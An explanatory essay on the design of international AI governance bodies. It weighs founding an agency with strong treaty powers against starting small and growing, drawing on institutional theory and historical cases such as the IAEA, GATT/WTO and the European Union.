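# International AI institutions: founded with full powers or grown from small beginnings

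## What does it mean for an institution to be founded strong or to grow strong?

Governments create international institutions to deal with matters that cross borders, such as air traffic, trade, epidemics and nuclear materials. Some began with a founding bargain, which is a negotiated package, usually a treaty, that settles a body's powers, membership and funding at its creation. Others grew gradually, starting with few powers and little money and gaining more through later decisions or simply through practice. The choice is now a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI). If governments create an international AI agency, must it have inspectors, legal powers and a large budget on its first day, or can it start as a small office and grow?

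People who want such an agency disagree about how it should start. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, endorsed the aim but argued that governments cannot wait through a ratification process like the IAEA's, which it said took a decade. In fact, the IAEA's statute took effect in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. The article proposed that governments first link their AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems, in a rapid-response network. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want a permanent agency that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies could start without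 a universal treaty. They think the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collected 49 proposals for new AI bodies and left open whether an informal club would be adequate at first.

### The basic terms

In its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations*, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines an international organization as one that is based on a treaty or another instrument of international law and has its own legal personality. Having legal personality means it can hold rights and bear responsibility separately from its members. The World Health Organization is an example.

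Political scientists often use a stricter definition. *International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) measured the authority of 76 organizations between 1950 and 2010. It requires an organization to have at least three member states, a written contract, a continuing capacity to take joint decisions and a permanent staff. The World Trade Organization (WTO) meets these criteria, but its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), does not. Neither does the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, whose secretariat the book classes as temporary.

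The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A state ratifies a treaty when it formally consents, at the international level, to be bound by it. Ratification often comes well after signature, and a treaty usually enters into force, and so binds its parties, only after a set number of states have ratified it.

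The World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, is partway through this process. China proposed it in 2025, but no country formally announced membership until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, and said the organization was still preparing to become fully operational. Sixteen months after the proposal, China's was the only reported ratification.

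States can also organize through informal organizations, which are standing intergovernmental bodies that rest on no treaty. The usual example is the G20, the regular meeting of large economies. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, placed such bodies on a spectrum, because some lack a treaty, some lack a permanent secretariat and some lack both. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) later described the appeal of these bodies, which let governments work together without giving up autonomy to an entity above them.

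A mandate is the set of tasks that members authorise a body to carry out. The Shanghai organization's mandate, as summarised in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. A mandate alone gives no authority over anyone. States grant authority in two ways, and Hooghe and colleagues build their whole measure on the difference:

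- Delegation means that states hand authority to an independent organ such as a secretariat or a court. The European Union's Court of Justice, for example, can fine a member state.
- Pooling means that states accept binding joint decisions that can pass without every member's consent. EU ministers, for example, adopt many laws by majority vote, and since the late 1980s a losing minority has voted against between 10 and 20 percent of EU legislation.

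When a government delegates authority to an independent organ, that organ may pursue its own agenda. When it pools authority with other members, a majority of them may outvote it. An AI agency could have either kind of authority without the other. Inspectors who could choose which data centres to visit would hold delegated authority. A council of governments that could halt a training run by majority vote would exercise pooled authority, even if the agency had few or no independent staff.

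### Powers on paper, powers in use, and money

"Strong" can refer to at least three things: an institution's powers on paper, its powers in use, and its money and staff. Powers on paper are what its founding text allows it to do. Powers in use are what it actually does with the staff, money and consent it has. People often treat money and staff as a stand-in for the other two.

Hooghe and colleagues deliberately measure only the powers an institution has on paper. They compare this to recording the speed limit rather than the number of drivers who break it. They have good reasons for this choice, since written rules are public, governments negotiate them with care, and other researchers can check the coding. But practice can differ widely from the text, as one of their own examples shows.

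The rules of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, let ministers decide some matters by majority. But under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, an informal understanding, a government could veto a decision that touched its "vital national interest". The Community's power shrank in practice, although its formal rules stayed the same. In 1982 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, tried to veto a deal on farm prices in order to win a smaller British contribution to the budget. The other members refused to accept the veto, arguing that the interest at stake had to concern the proposal itself. The Community had therefore begun to regain power in practice before the Single European Act of 1986 rewrote the treaty and extended majority voting to matters affecting the single market. The earlier treaty text showed neither the loss nor the recovery, but it still mattered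 because the majority could return to the formal voting rule when it lost patience with the veto.

Budgets are also a misleading measure of an institution's strength, though they are easy to count. Hooghe and colleagues point out that how much an organization spends is a poor guide to its ability to decide how the money is spent. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, handles billions of dollars a year but cannot oblige a government to do anything.

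| Body | Powers on paper | Powers in use | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Maghreb Union, after 1994 | Fairly strong: a treaty, a council of heads of state, a standing secretariat | Weak: the heads of state stopped meeting | Weak: a small secretariat |
| GATT, 1948–1994 | Weak: an agreement with no standing assembly or executive | Strong: members cut tariffs through it in round after round | Weak: hardly any administration of its own |
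| World Food Programme | Weak: no authority to bind governments | Weak over states: it works where governments let it in | Strong: billions of dollars a year |
| European Economic Community, 1966–1982 | Strong: majority votes on some matters | Middling: a member could plead a vital interest | Strong: a large budget and a permanent civil service |

These gradings are rough. For instance, Hooghe and colleagues keep the Arab Maghreb Union in their sample as a borderline case because its ministers kept meeting after their presidents stopped.

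### Narrow, weak or poor

The number of subjects a body deals with can also be confused with how firmly it can bind its members on any of them. Hooghe and colleagues made this mistake at first. When they began in 2005, two teams independently scored organizations on a single scale of how far each stood above its member states. The teams agreed reasonably well, placing the EU ahead of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and Mercosur ahead of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Hooghe and colleagues then realised that the scale mixed up the scope of an organization's portfolio with the depth of its authority, and they rebuilt it.

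Their definition of authority helps to distinguish breadth from depth. A has authority over B with respect to a set of actions C, and this is authority rather than mere power only if B recognises an obligation to obey. Breadth is how much C covers, and depth is how firmly A can bind B within it.

To gauge depth, they look at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members who do not pay, and making policy. For each kind, they ask who sets the agenda, who decides, by what vote, and how binding the result is. A decision is non-binding if compliance is voluntary or if objections from one or several countries can postpone or annul it. It is partially binding if a single state can opt out while the rest stay bound, and binding if none of these exceptions applies. They also record whether member states must ratify a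 decision before it takes effect, since a majority vote that each parliament must then approve is much weaker than it looks.

Institutions vary just as much in breadth. Of the 76 organizations, 29 dealt with three or fewer of 25 listed policy fields, and 28 dealt with more than ten. The European Coal and Steel Community covered two industries, but its 1951 founding treaty gave it an executive, the High Authority, which it described as supranational. The UN General Assembly can discuss almost anything, but it can mostly only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs.

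A proposal to "start small" may mean three different things: an agency with a narrow mandate, one with weak authority, or one with little money. Chesterman and Hall want an agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a trusted forum for sharing information about risks. It would have a broad mandate but weak authority, and would not license every model. An agency that only checked declared AI data centres, but whose inspectors could enter them without permission, would have a narrow mandate and strong authority. It would be much harder to get through a legislature and would probably cost more.

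### Why anyone would insist on scale at the start

The argument for starting an institution large depends on the claim that some goals yield little until effort passes a certain level. A bridge, for example, is no use until it reaches the other side, whereas a food programme with half the money can still feed about half the people.

In *Nonincremental Policy Making*, the political scientist Paul Schulman (1975) argued that some policies are indivisible and that governments cannot pursue them by small adjustments, using manned space exploration as his case. In a later book, according to a summary by the bookseller Powell's, he traced many policy failures to a mismatch between the scale an objective requires and the political and organizational resources applied to it, and warned of the special hazards of large-scale policy.

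For AI, the argument is easiest to see with verification, meaning checks that a state or company keeps its commitments. Suppose governments agree to limit the training of certain models, but inspectors can see only a third of the world's large data centres. Anyone who wanted to cheat would use the other two thirds, so inspecting a third of the centres would provide much less than a third of the assurance that inspecting all of them would.

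I would not dispute the arithmetic, but it settles less than it seems to.

Governments can learn from a threshold how much capacity a task needs, but not when they will need it. A threshold therefore justifies founding an agency at full scale only if the agency could not grow past it later, or could not do so in time. Even Schulman's own example leaves room for doubt, because NASA was already nearly three years old, and busy with smaller projects, when President Kennedy committed it to a Moon landing in 1961. For AI, the harder problem is whether an agency could grow in time. Chesterman and Hall cite the speed of the technology as a reason to begin now with whoever is willing. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years could take the same speed as a reason to doubt that a modest agency would grow soon enough.

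Many well-known bodies, however, had humble beginnings. Siegele gives three examples in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, written for The Economist. CERN, the European physics laboratory, started in 1952 in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen. The IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979. Siegele also says that the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded in 1944, held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules, but its council adopted a first set in 1948.

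The examples are weaker evidence than they look. Borrowed offices suggest that a body has little money, but it may still have considerable formal powers, as the IAEA did when it worked out of a hotel. The examples are also skewed by selection, because people remember the small bodies that became important and rarely cite the ones that stayed small or closed.

### A test for comparing cases

Anecdotes about hotels and moon rockets will not decide the matter, but the histories of actual institutions can help if one puts the same questions to each:

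1. What could the body do at its creation, on paper and in practice, and with what money and staff?
2. What could it do later?
3. What caused the change?
4. How long did it take?

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe brought together the two sides of the Cold War. From 1975 it held occasional conferences and did little more. Fifteen years later, in 1990, it acquired a ministerial council and a secretariat, and in 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. The main cause of the change was the end of the Cold War, which the conference's designers had not arranged.

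Whether an institution was founded strong or grew strong depends on when we date its founding. Hooghe and colleagues count this body only from 1990, when it first met their definition of an organization, which suits their purposes but leaves out its early years. The WTO raises the same problem on a larger scale. It had a binding system for settling disputes when it opened in 1995, but if we date it from the GATT, it is the product of 47 years of growth followed by a second large bargain. It is fairer to start from the first standing arrangement and treat any later treaty as one of the causes of change. Many histories of gradual growth then include a founding bargain partway through, so a government that plans to open an AI office and expand it later has to ask what would bring the other governments back to negotiate.

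## Why might the founding moment fix what an institution can later do?

There are several reasons to think governments that found a small agency will later refuse to expand it, or will at least demand more in return than they would have at the start. Some of these reasons, however, also count against starting with a large one.

### Critical junctures

Many scholars of institutions see history as long stretches of stability interrupted by short "critical junctures", when far more choices are open than usual. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period has to be short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the next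 year.

On this definition, a juncture belongs to a particular institution. A war may leave many institutions untouched, and an institution may face a juncture in quiet times. A juncture also need not end in change, since leaders may seriously consider a reform and then return to the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that researchers who ignore these near misses will draw biased conclusions. The warning also applies to anyone who cites the founding of the United Nations as proof that governments should act quickly when such an opportunity arises, because a fair count would include the times when governments tried and nothing changed.

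In practice, people negotiating a treaty also cannot yet confirm that they are at a juncture, since that depends partly on whether choices matter less afterwards.

### Increasing returns

Path dependence is the usual explanation for why options close. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step more attractive relative to the alternatives. This is narrower than the way people often use it, to mean only that history matters.

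Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds, and so does the chance of drawing red next time. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw shifts the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture always settles, but nobody can predict where, and a hundred repetitions would probably produce a hundred different mixtures.

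Something similar could happen to an AI agency that began by collecting voluntary reports from companies. Companies would build their record-keeping around its forms, ministries would hire people who knew the procedure, and everyone would expect the others to keep using it. Switching to compulsory inspection would then become harder each year, even for governments that would have preferred inspection at the outset. Pierson expects such effects to be stronger in politics than in markets. A badly run public body seldom has a competitor that can take its customers, and it is hard to tell which part of a complicated system is failing. The politicians who bear the burden of a change have also often left office before its benefits arrive.

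As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than one percent of the population (half that for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades and 21 did not, so positive feedback does not guarantee persistence.

The urn model also leaves out power. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where drivers settle on one side of the road through a series of accidents, such as dogs running into traffic. But Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe, a 1794 official rule made Paris keep right, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice across much of the continent. For an AI agency, early decisions by a few powerful governments would probably matter more than many small coincidences.

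Increasing returns give founders a reason to choose carefully, but not necessarily to build something large. A small office that its members find useful can benefit from them too. The danger is greater for an agency that starts with one kind of work, such as voluntary reporting, when its founders ultimately want it to do another.

### The arithmetic of amendment

Treaties add a legal obstacle, because negotiators write the amendment rules into the treaty itself. If those rules require every member's consent, any member can veto new powers. That includes members that raised no objections at the founding but have since changed governments, and members that joined because the body had so few powers.

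If each member of a 30-member body accepts an amendment with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the amendment has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, chance of passing under a unanimity rule. Under a two-thirds rule, it fails only when at least 11 members refuse, which would happen about once in nine million attempts. With 100 members, an amendment requiring unanimity would pass only 0.6 percent of the time.

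These figures depend heavily on the assumption that governments decide independently, when in fact they watch their allies and rivals closely. Here is how the result changes if they do not:

| How the 30 members decide | Success under unanimity | Success under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently, at 0.95 | 21% | Over 99.99% |
| In three blocs of ten, each bloc at 0.95 | 86% | 99% |
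| All together, at 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| One always refuses, the rest independently at 0.95 | 0% | Over 99.99% |

So 21 percent may be far too low for a group of close allies and far too high for a group that includes two determined rivals. The calculation also treats the text of the amendment as fixed, but governments can rewrite it to win over a reluctant member, and a member that knows its consent is indispensable can demand something in return. A two-thirds rule also doesn't help much if governments don't get around to ratifying, as has happened with an amendment the IAEA's members approved in 1999.

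If a treaty has no amendment rule, the Vienna Convention lets the willing members amend it, but the amendment does not bind members that don't agree to it. An amendment expanding an agency's inspection powers would therefore be of little use if the member its inspectors most needed to visit had stayed out.

A veto that makes it hard to give a body new powers also protects the powers it already has. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, observed that the European Community's unanimity requirement made reforms difficult to pass and then difficult to undo, even when governments came to regret them. This is a good reason to ask for important powers at the start.

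Founders often want rigid rules, perhaps because they fear that their rivals will one day run the institution. Pierson points out that obstacles to change can make agreements possible that nobody would otherwise trust. A state might accept inspectors only if a later majority could not expand the inspectors' powers without that state's consent. Rules that are easy to amend would help a small agency grow, but they could also deter the members it most needs.

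### What a package can buy

Founders can also accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another. Suppose country A would gain 5 from an inspection system and country B would lose 3, while B would gain 4 from shared access to advanced computing and A would lose 2. If the measures were proposed separately, B would veto the inspection system and A would veto shared computing. Together, the measures give A a net gain of 3 and B a net gain of 1, so both can sign.

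Consistent with this logic, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) predict in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states will put more issues into an agreement when they disagree more sharply over how to divide its benefits. The order of events matters because if A shares its computing first, as a gesture of goodwill, and raises inspections five years later, it has already given away what it could have traded.

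Governments can assemble a new package later, as they did when they created the WTO. But they have to find fresh concessions, and a large package can take years to negotiate and still lose a country over one part. Negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted from 1973 to 1982, and the United States then stayed out because it objected to the rules on deep-sea mining.

Strong rules may also be easier to accept before anyone knows who will gain from them. For example, a rule might leave 20 of the 30 members better off by 3 each and the other ten worse off by 4 each. If no member can tell which group it will be in, each expects an average gain of about 0.67, and all of them may sign. Once the ten losers know who they are, any one of them can block the rule if adopting it requires unanimity. *Incomplete Designs*, a law-review article, lists "imperfect veils of ignorance" among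 the problems that arise when designers leave institutional decisions to later actors.

Governments have already lost some of this ignorance about AI. A few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and the governments of those countries already know that inspectors would come to them. They know far less about who will lead in ten years, or whose citizens a serious accident would hurt. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for rules on sharing warnings about accidents than for rules that would restrain today's leaders in AI.

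### Winners that bind themselves

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, explains why the strongest state might agree to restrain itself by studying the rare periods when states have to rebuild international order, especially after major wars. A state that has just won such a war has more power than it can expect to keep. It could dominate weaker states or abandon them, and they have reason to fear both. If the winner instead accepts institutions that limit how it uses its power, weaker states have less reason to resist it. The winner gives up some immediate advantage, but it avoids having to coerce them constantly and secures rules that may still serve it after its lead has shrunk.

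The founding moment matters in this account because the bargain depends on an unusual gap in power. The winner has a lot to offer, the old order has collapsed, and the winner knows that its position will probably weaken. Ikenberry compares the settlements that followed 1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War, and argues that the resulting order depends on how well the leading states can commit themselves and restrain their power. Democracies have an advantage in making such commitments because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and a leader cannot easily reverse those decisions alone.

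Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted its central idea, that institutions such as NATO and the WTO can bind a dominant state. If that state can ignore the rules when they seriously harm its interests, the founding bargain fixes much less than it seems to. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq without authorisation from the Security Council it had helped to create. Ikenberry discussed that war, the rise of China and the first Trump administration in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which describes the administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. Still, a rule can give a state more to lose by breaking it without making a breach impossible, and much of Ikenberry's argument depends only on this weaker claim.

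A country with a temporary lead in AI would have a similar motive to write rules while it was ahead. But it would not have a defeated rival or a collapsed international order, and it might expect its lead to grow.

### Does major change require a crisis?

Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) makes the point about war more generally, arguing that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." Its examples are the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA, which it traces to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

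Many institutions were created without a crisis. Governments founded an international telegraph union in 1865 and a postal union in 1874, largely because incompatible rules and charges were a nuisance. Chesterman could fairly reply that "global order" does not mean postal and telegraph services. The WTO is a stronger counterexample. Governments negotiated it between 1986 and 1994 and gave it binding procedures for settling disputes, without a war or an economic collapse prompting them. They were worried about rival trading blocs and American threats of unilateral sanctions, among other things, but if such worries count as a crisis, few negotiations happen without one.

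Timing raises a similar problem. The IAEA's statute took effect twelve years after Hiroshima. If a delay that long is allowed, almost any twentieth-century institution followed a disaster.

Chesterman also says that swift action is sometimes possible, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, so governments had an alarming discovery to respond to, though most of the harm they feared still lay ahead. Climate change, by contrast, is a slow-moving crisis on which Chesterman says action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. A crisis is therefore not enough for major change, nor is it always necessary. These cases better fit the narrower claim that governments rarely build large new security institutions without a shock, but have built strong institutions for trade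 and technical coordination in calmer times.

In another work, Chesterman and Hall wrote that governments should not wait for an AI crisis before acting. The two positions are compatible if governments can create a modest agency now but a powerful one only after a shock. In that case, what they prepare before the shock matters.

### Founders who cannot see ahead

The argument so far assumes that founders know what they want to fix in place. Pierson questions this in *The Limits of Design*, arguing that an institution will serve its founders' long-term aims by design only if they are trying to achieve results, care about the distant future and can foresee the effects of what they build.

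Founders often fall short on all three counts. They may copy a form because it looks appropriate, which is a risk when so many proposals for AI borrow the model of the IAEA, CERN or the IPCC. They may also care mainly about the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the American pension system's long-run finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Party organisations and watchful interest groups can make politicians look further ahead, but Pierson notes that these pressures tend to be weakest when an institution is founded, because the settled structures they rely on do not exist yet.

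Even careful founders can misjudge how important the powers they assign will become. The designers of Canada's federation wanted a strong central government, partly in reaction to the American Civil War. They left the provinces responsible for matters that seemed trivial at the time, including much of what later became social policy. Pierson explains that as governments took on more of this work, the provinces grew so important that Canada became less centralised than the United States.

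An AI agency could easily repeat this mistake. Its founders might define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and developers might then reach the same capabilities with much less. The veto that stops later opponents from removing good powers would then also stop members from updating the obsolete definition. Chesterman recalls David Collingridge's dilemma that acting on a new technology is easy early on, when it is hard to know what to do, and becomes harder as knowledge grows.

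Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal expect states to respond to this kind of uncertainty with flexibility. An agreement may have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty in hard times while the rest stands, or it may let members renegotiate the whole agreement. They also expect less flexibility as membership grows, because renegotiation is harder with many parties. These predictions assume rational designers, so Pierson's doubts about founders apply to them too.

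Founders can give an agency full powers from the start and still keep it flexible by setting a date for reviewing or ending those powers. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, with its supranational High Authority, had a 50-year term and expired in 2002. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

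A review clause guarantees a meeting but doesn't change the amendment rule. An expiry clause closes the institution unless governments agree to renew it, which can be dangerous. If an agency's 30 members had to renew it unanimously, and each independently agreed with probability 0.95, the agency would close about 79 percent of the time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead let a majority of its parties decide on its extension.

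## How can a small institution gain powers it was not given?

Institutions sometimes gain powers without an amendment to their founding treaty. The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces, yet the General Assembly sent the first armed one to Egypt in 1956, and the UN has run dozens of operations since. The International Court of Justice had already advised in 1949 that the UN has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if the Charter does not list them. But the force in Egypt relied on Egypt's consent. When Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, the UN began pulling its soldiers out, less than three weeks before the Six-Day War.

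An institution can therefore exercise powers well beyond those it was formally given, but the additional powers are easier to lose than the formal ones. How far it can exceed its formal powers depends on how it acquires the additional ones.

### One task leads to another

David Mitrany's *A Working Peace System* (1943) proposed building peace through agencies with practical jobs, such as running railways and shipping, rather than through a world constitution. Each agency would have the powers its job required, and would gain others as the job changed. Governments would never have to decide in the abstract how much sovereignty to give up. This approach became known as functionalism.

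Ernst Haas gave the idea a more political form in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. In the process he called spillover, governments put one sector under joint rules, then find that the rules work badly because closely related matters, such as transport charges, are still under national control. Companies, unions and the new body's officials press for joint rules for those matters too, and governments often agree because they would otherwise lose some of what they have already gained.

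An AI body that collected accident reports might gain powers one step at a time. Reports from different countries are hard to compare without shared definitions, and shared definitions are of limited use without shared tests. Proper tests may require access to models that companies have not released. That access would expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, so a government might prefer to accept poor comparisons.

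Spillover stops when governments object more to the next step than to the gap it would fill. In 1965 France boycotted the European Community's main meetings for about half a year rather than accept a stronger Commission and more majority voting. Haas later conceded that the theory had underrated leaders like Charles de Gaulle.

### Staff who define the problem

An institution's own staff can also enlarge its work. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore complained that theories of why states create organizations paid little attention to what the organizations did afterwards, even though many strayed from the aims the theories gave them. Their explanation, developed in *Rules for the World*, is that international organizations are bureaucracies with authority to make rules. Staff help to decide what counts as a problem by collecting information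 and sorting it into categories. Governments may then turn to the same staff for a solution, because few other people have the data. One of their cases is how the International Monetary Fund used its expertise to expand.

Staff can expand an institution's powers even without expertise of their own. According to *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*, officials at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, moved into bioethics before anyone else by recruiting outside experts, although the subject was closer to other organizations' mandates. This worked only because states were not deadlocked on the issue.

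Bioethics also shows that a wider mandate may add little to an institution's authority. UNESCO's members adopted a universal declaration on bioethics in 2005, but it binds nobody. The political scientist Julia Gray found that many international economic organizations had expanded their scope, often to attract outside funding. An AI secretariat could add training courses, conferences and reports for years without getting any closer to having the power to inspect data centres.

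### Adding rules, reinterpreting them or leaving them alone

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, adopt four types of change from earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen:

- Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, sometimes slowly.
- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones or beside them. Europe's Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones.
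- Conversion turns existing rules to new ends. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually made it a broader community organization.
- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world changes around them. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them, which helped to keep it in power.

The type of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

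| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement | Conversion |

Conversion is the most encouraging type for anyone who wants to start small. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, a political compromise left it very weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

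I doubt that an AI agency could repeat this. The commission's staff could rely on courts that employers had to obey, and few international bodies have that kind of support. Governments also usually keep strong vetoes over international bodies, which puts most of these bodies in the top row of the table. Supporters of an AI agency would do better to aim for layering, for example by adding an inspection agreement for willing members to a reporting system that everyone has joined. But the inspection agreement, like some amendments, would bind only the members that accepted it.

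### Growth through failure

Sometimes an institution grows because its founders left something out. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward?*, describe a cycle in the European Union:

1. Governments that want different things settle for the least that all of them will accept.
2. The resulting institution has gaps, and the gaps lead to a crisis.
3. Governments again agree on the least they can, but this still gives the institution more authority than before.
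4. The remaining gaps lead to the next crisis.

Their main case is the euro. Its founders created a single currency and central bank, but left national authorities to supervise and rescue banks that operated across borders. When the financial crisis came, some governments could not rescue their banks without risking insolvency. The remedies were also incomplete. In December 2011 the European Central Bank began offering banks unusually long loans, which seemed to calm the markets for Spanish and Italian government debt. But the loans also tied the banks' finances more closely to their governments', which led to another crisis the following summer.

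*Failing forward? Crises and patterns of European integration* (2021), by the same three scholars, explains when the cycle is likely to operate. The crisis has to be severe, which usually means that it affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the institution's survival. The institution should already have some authority in the area, because officials with none have little leverage over governments. Reversing integration must also be very damaging. Greece and Cyprus accepted harsh austerity rather than leave the euro, and even sceptical governments thought it safer to keep them in.

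Even then, the cycle can stop. EU governments did not respond effectively to attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland, partly because opponents of stronger action made persuasive arguments for doing nothing. An institution's growth can also provoke a backlash. European courts expanded the rights of EU citizens living in other member states, and British resentment of this helped the campaign to leave the EU.

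A new AI body with an advisory role would probably fail two of these conditions. It would have almost no authority to build on, and governments could abandon it with few consequences. A severe AI accident might well persuade governments to act, but they could just as easily create something else instead of strengthening that body. The cycle can also do great harm. Jones and colleagues call the economic effects catastrophic for the citizens of many of the countries in crisis, and governments may not get a second attempt after the worst kinds of AI accident.

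### Three places to begin

So far, growth has mostly been a by-product of something else, but governments can also plan for it. Abbott and Snidal observe in *Pathways to International Cooperation* (2004) that states often cannot move straight to strong cooperation. They may be unsure about the nature of the problem, what their partners can do and how people at home will react. A gradual approach lets them commit only as far as they are comfortable, learn more, and then decide whether to go further.

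Cooperation can vary in its substance, in how many states take part and in how legally binding it is. Governments can start low on any one of these:

| Starting point | What states postpone | What has to happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding declaration or recommendation | Legal force | States make the duties binding |
| Agreement among a few states | Wide membership | Other states join |
| Framework convention | Firm duties | States agree on protocols and ratify them |

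The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, began with a non-binding recommendation on foreign bribery in 1994, and its members signed a binding convention in 1997. Starting this way suits governments that are unsure whether they can keep a promise, because breaking a non-binding agreement has milder consequences. But a government that never intended to comply can also sign one, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of who would accept inspectors.

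Starting with a few states lets the keenest write the rules, which may annoy the others. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has attracted members well beyond Europe. But Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that Brazil did not join until 2022 and that India had still not joined when they wrote, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations.

Framework conventions usually contain broad objectives, vague but binding commitments, and arrangements for further negotiation, such as a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. Firm duties come in later protocols, as with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In most cases, only parties to the convention can join its protocols, so states have a reason to join the convention early even if they are undecided about what should follow.

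A framework convention may never lead to a useful protocol. Villalobos and Maas favour such a convention for AI but warn that many earlier ones have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid in which states write firm duties into the original treaty wherever they already agree and leave the rest for later. The Basel Convention of 1989 did this for hazardous waste. It set detailed rules for moving waste across borders and left the question of who pays for damage to a protocol. The parties adopted that protocol in 1999, but two decades later it had not entered into force because too few had ratified it. The hybrid therefore works best if founders postpone only what the institution can do without.

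### Starting with the keenest members

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known formal case for starting with few members in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They claim that large organizations that started small will tend to cooperate more deeply than those that started with many members.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates a model in which each state has a preferred depth of cooperation and members vote on a single depth that applies to all of them. The example has 11 states, ranked from the keenest to the most reluctant. If all of them join and a simple majority decides, they settle on the depth the sixth state wants. If only the five keenest join, they settle on what the third wants, which is much deeper. They can then admit the others as those become more willing to cooperate.

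Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that decisions need a two-thirds majority. A smaller example shows why this matters. Suppose five states prefer depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 0 means no agreement. Each votes for whichever option is closer to its own preference, and any change needs the votes of two thirds of the members.

The two keenest states, at 10 and 8, start alone and split the difference at 9. When the state at 6 joins, it and the state at 8 have the two votes out of three needed to lower the depth to 8. When the state at 4 joins, going lower would take three votes out of four, and only two members want to. When the state at 2 joins, it would take four out of five, and only three want to, so the group stays at 8 with all five states as members.

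If all five had founded the body together and raised the depth step by step from 0, the states at 2 and 4 would have stopped them at 4. The table compares this with what happens if a simple majority can change the depth:

| Members | Depth under a two-thirds rule | Depth under simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 6, 8 and 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All five, admitted one by one | 8 | 6 |
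| All five from the start | 4 | 6 |

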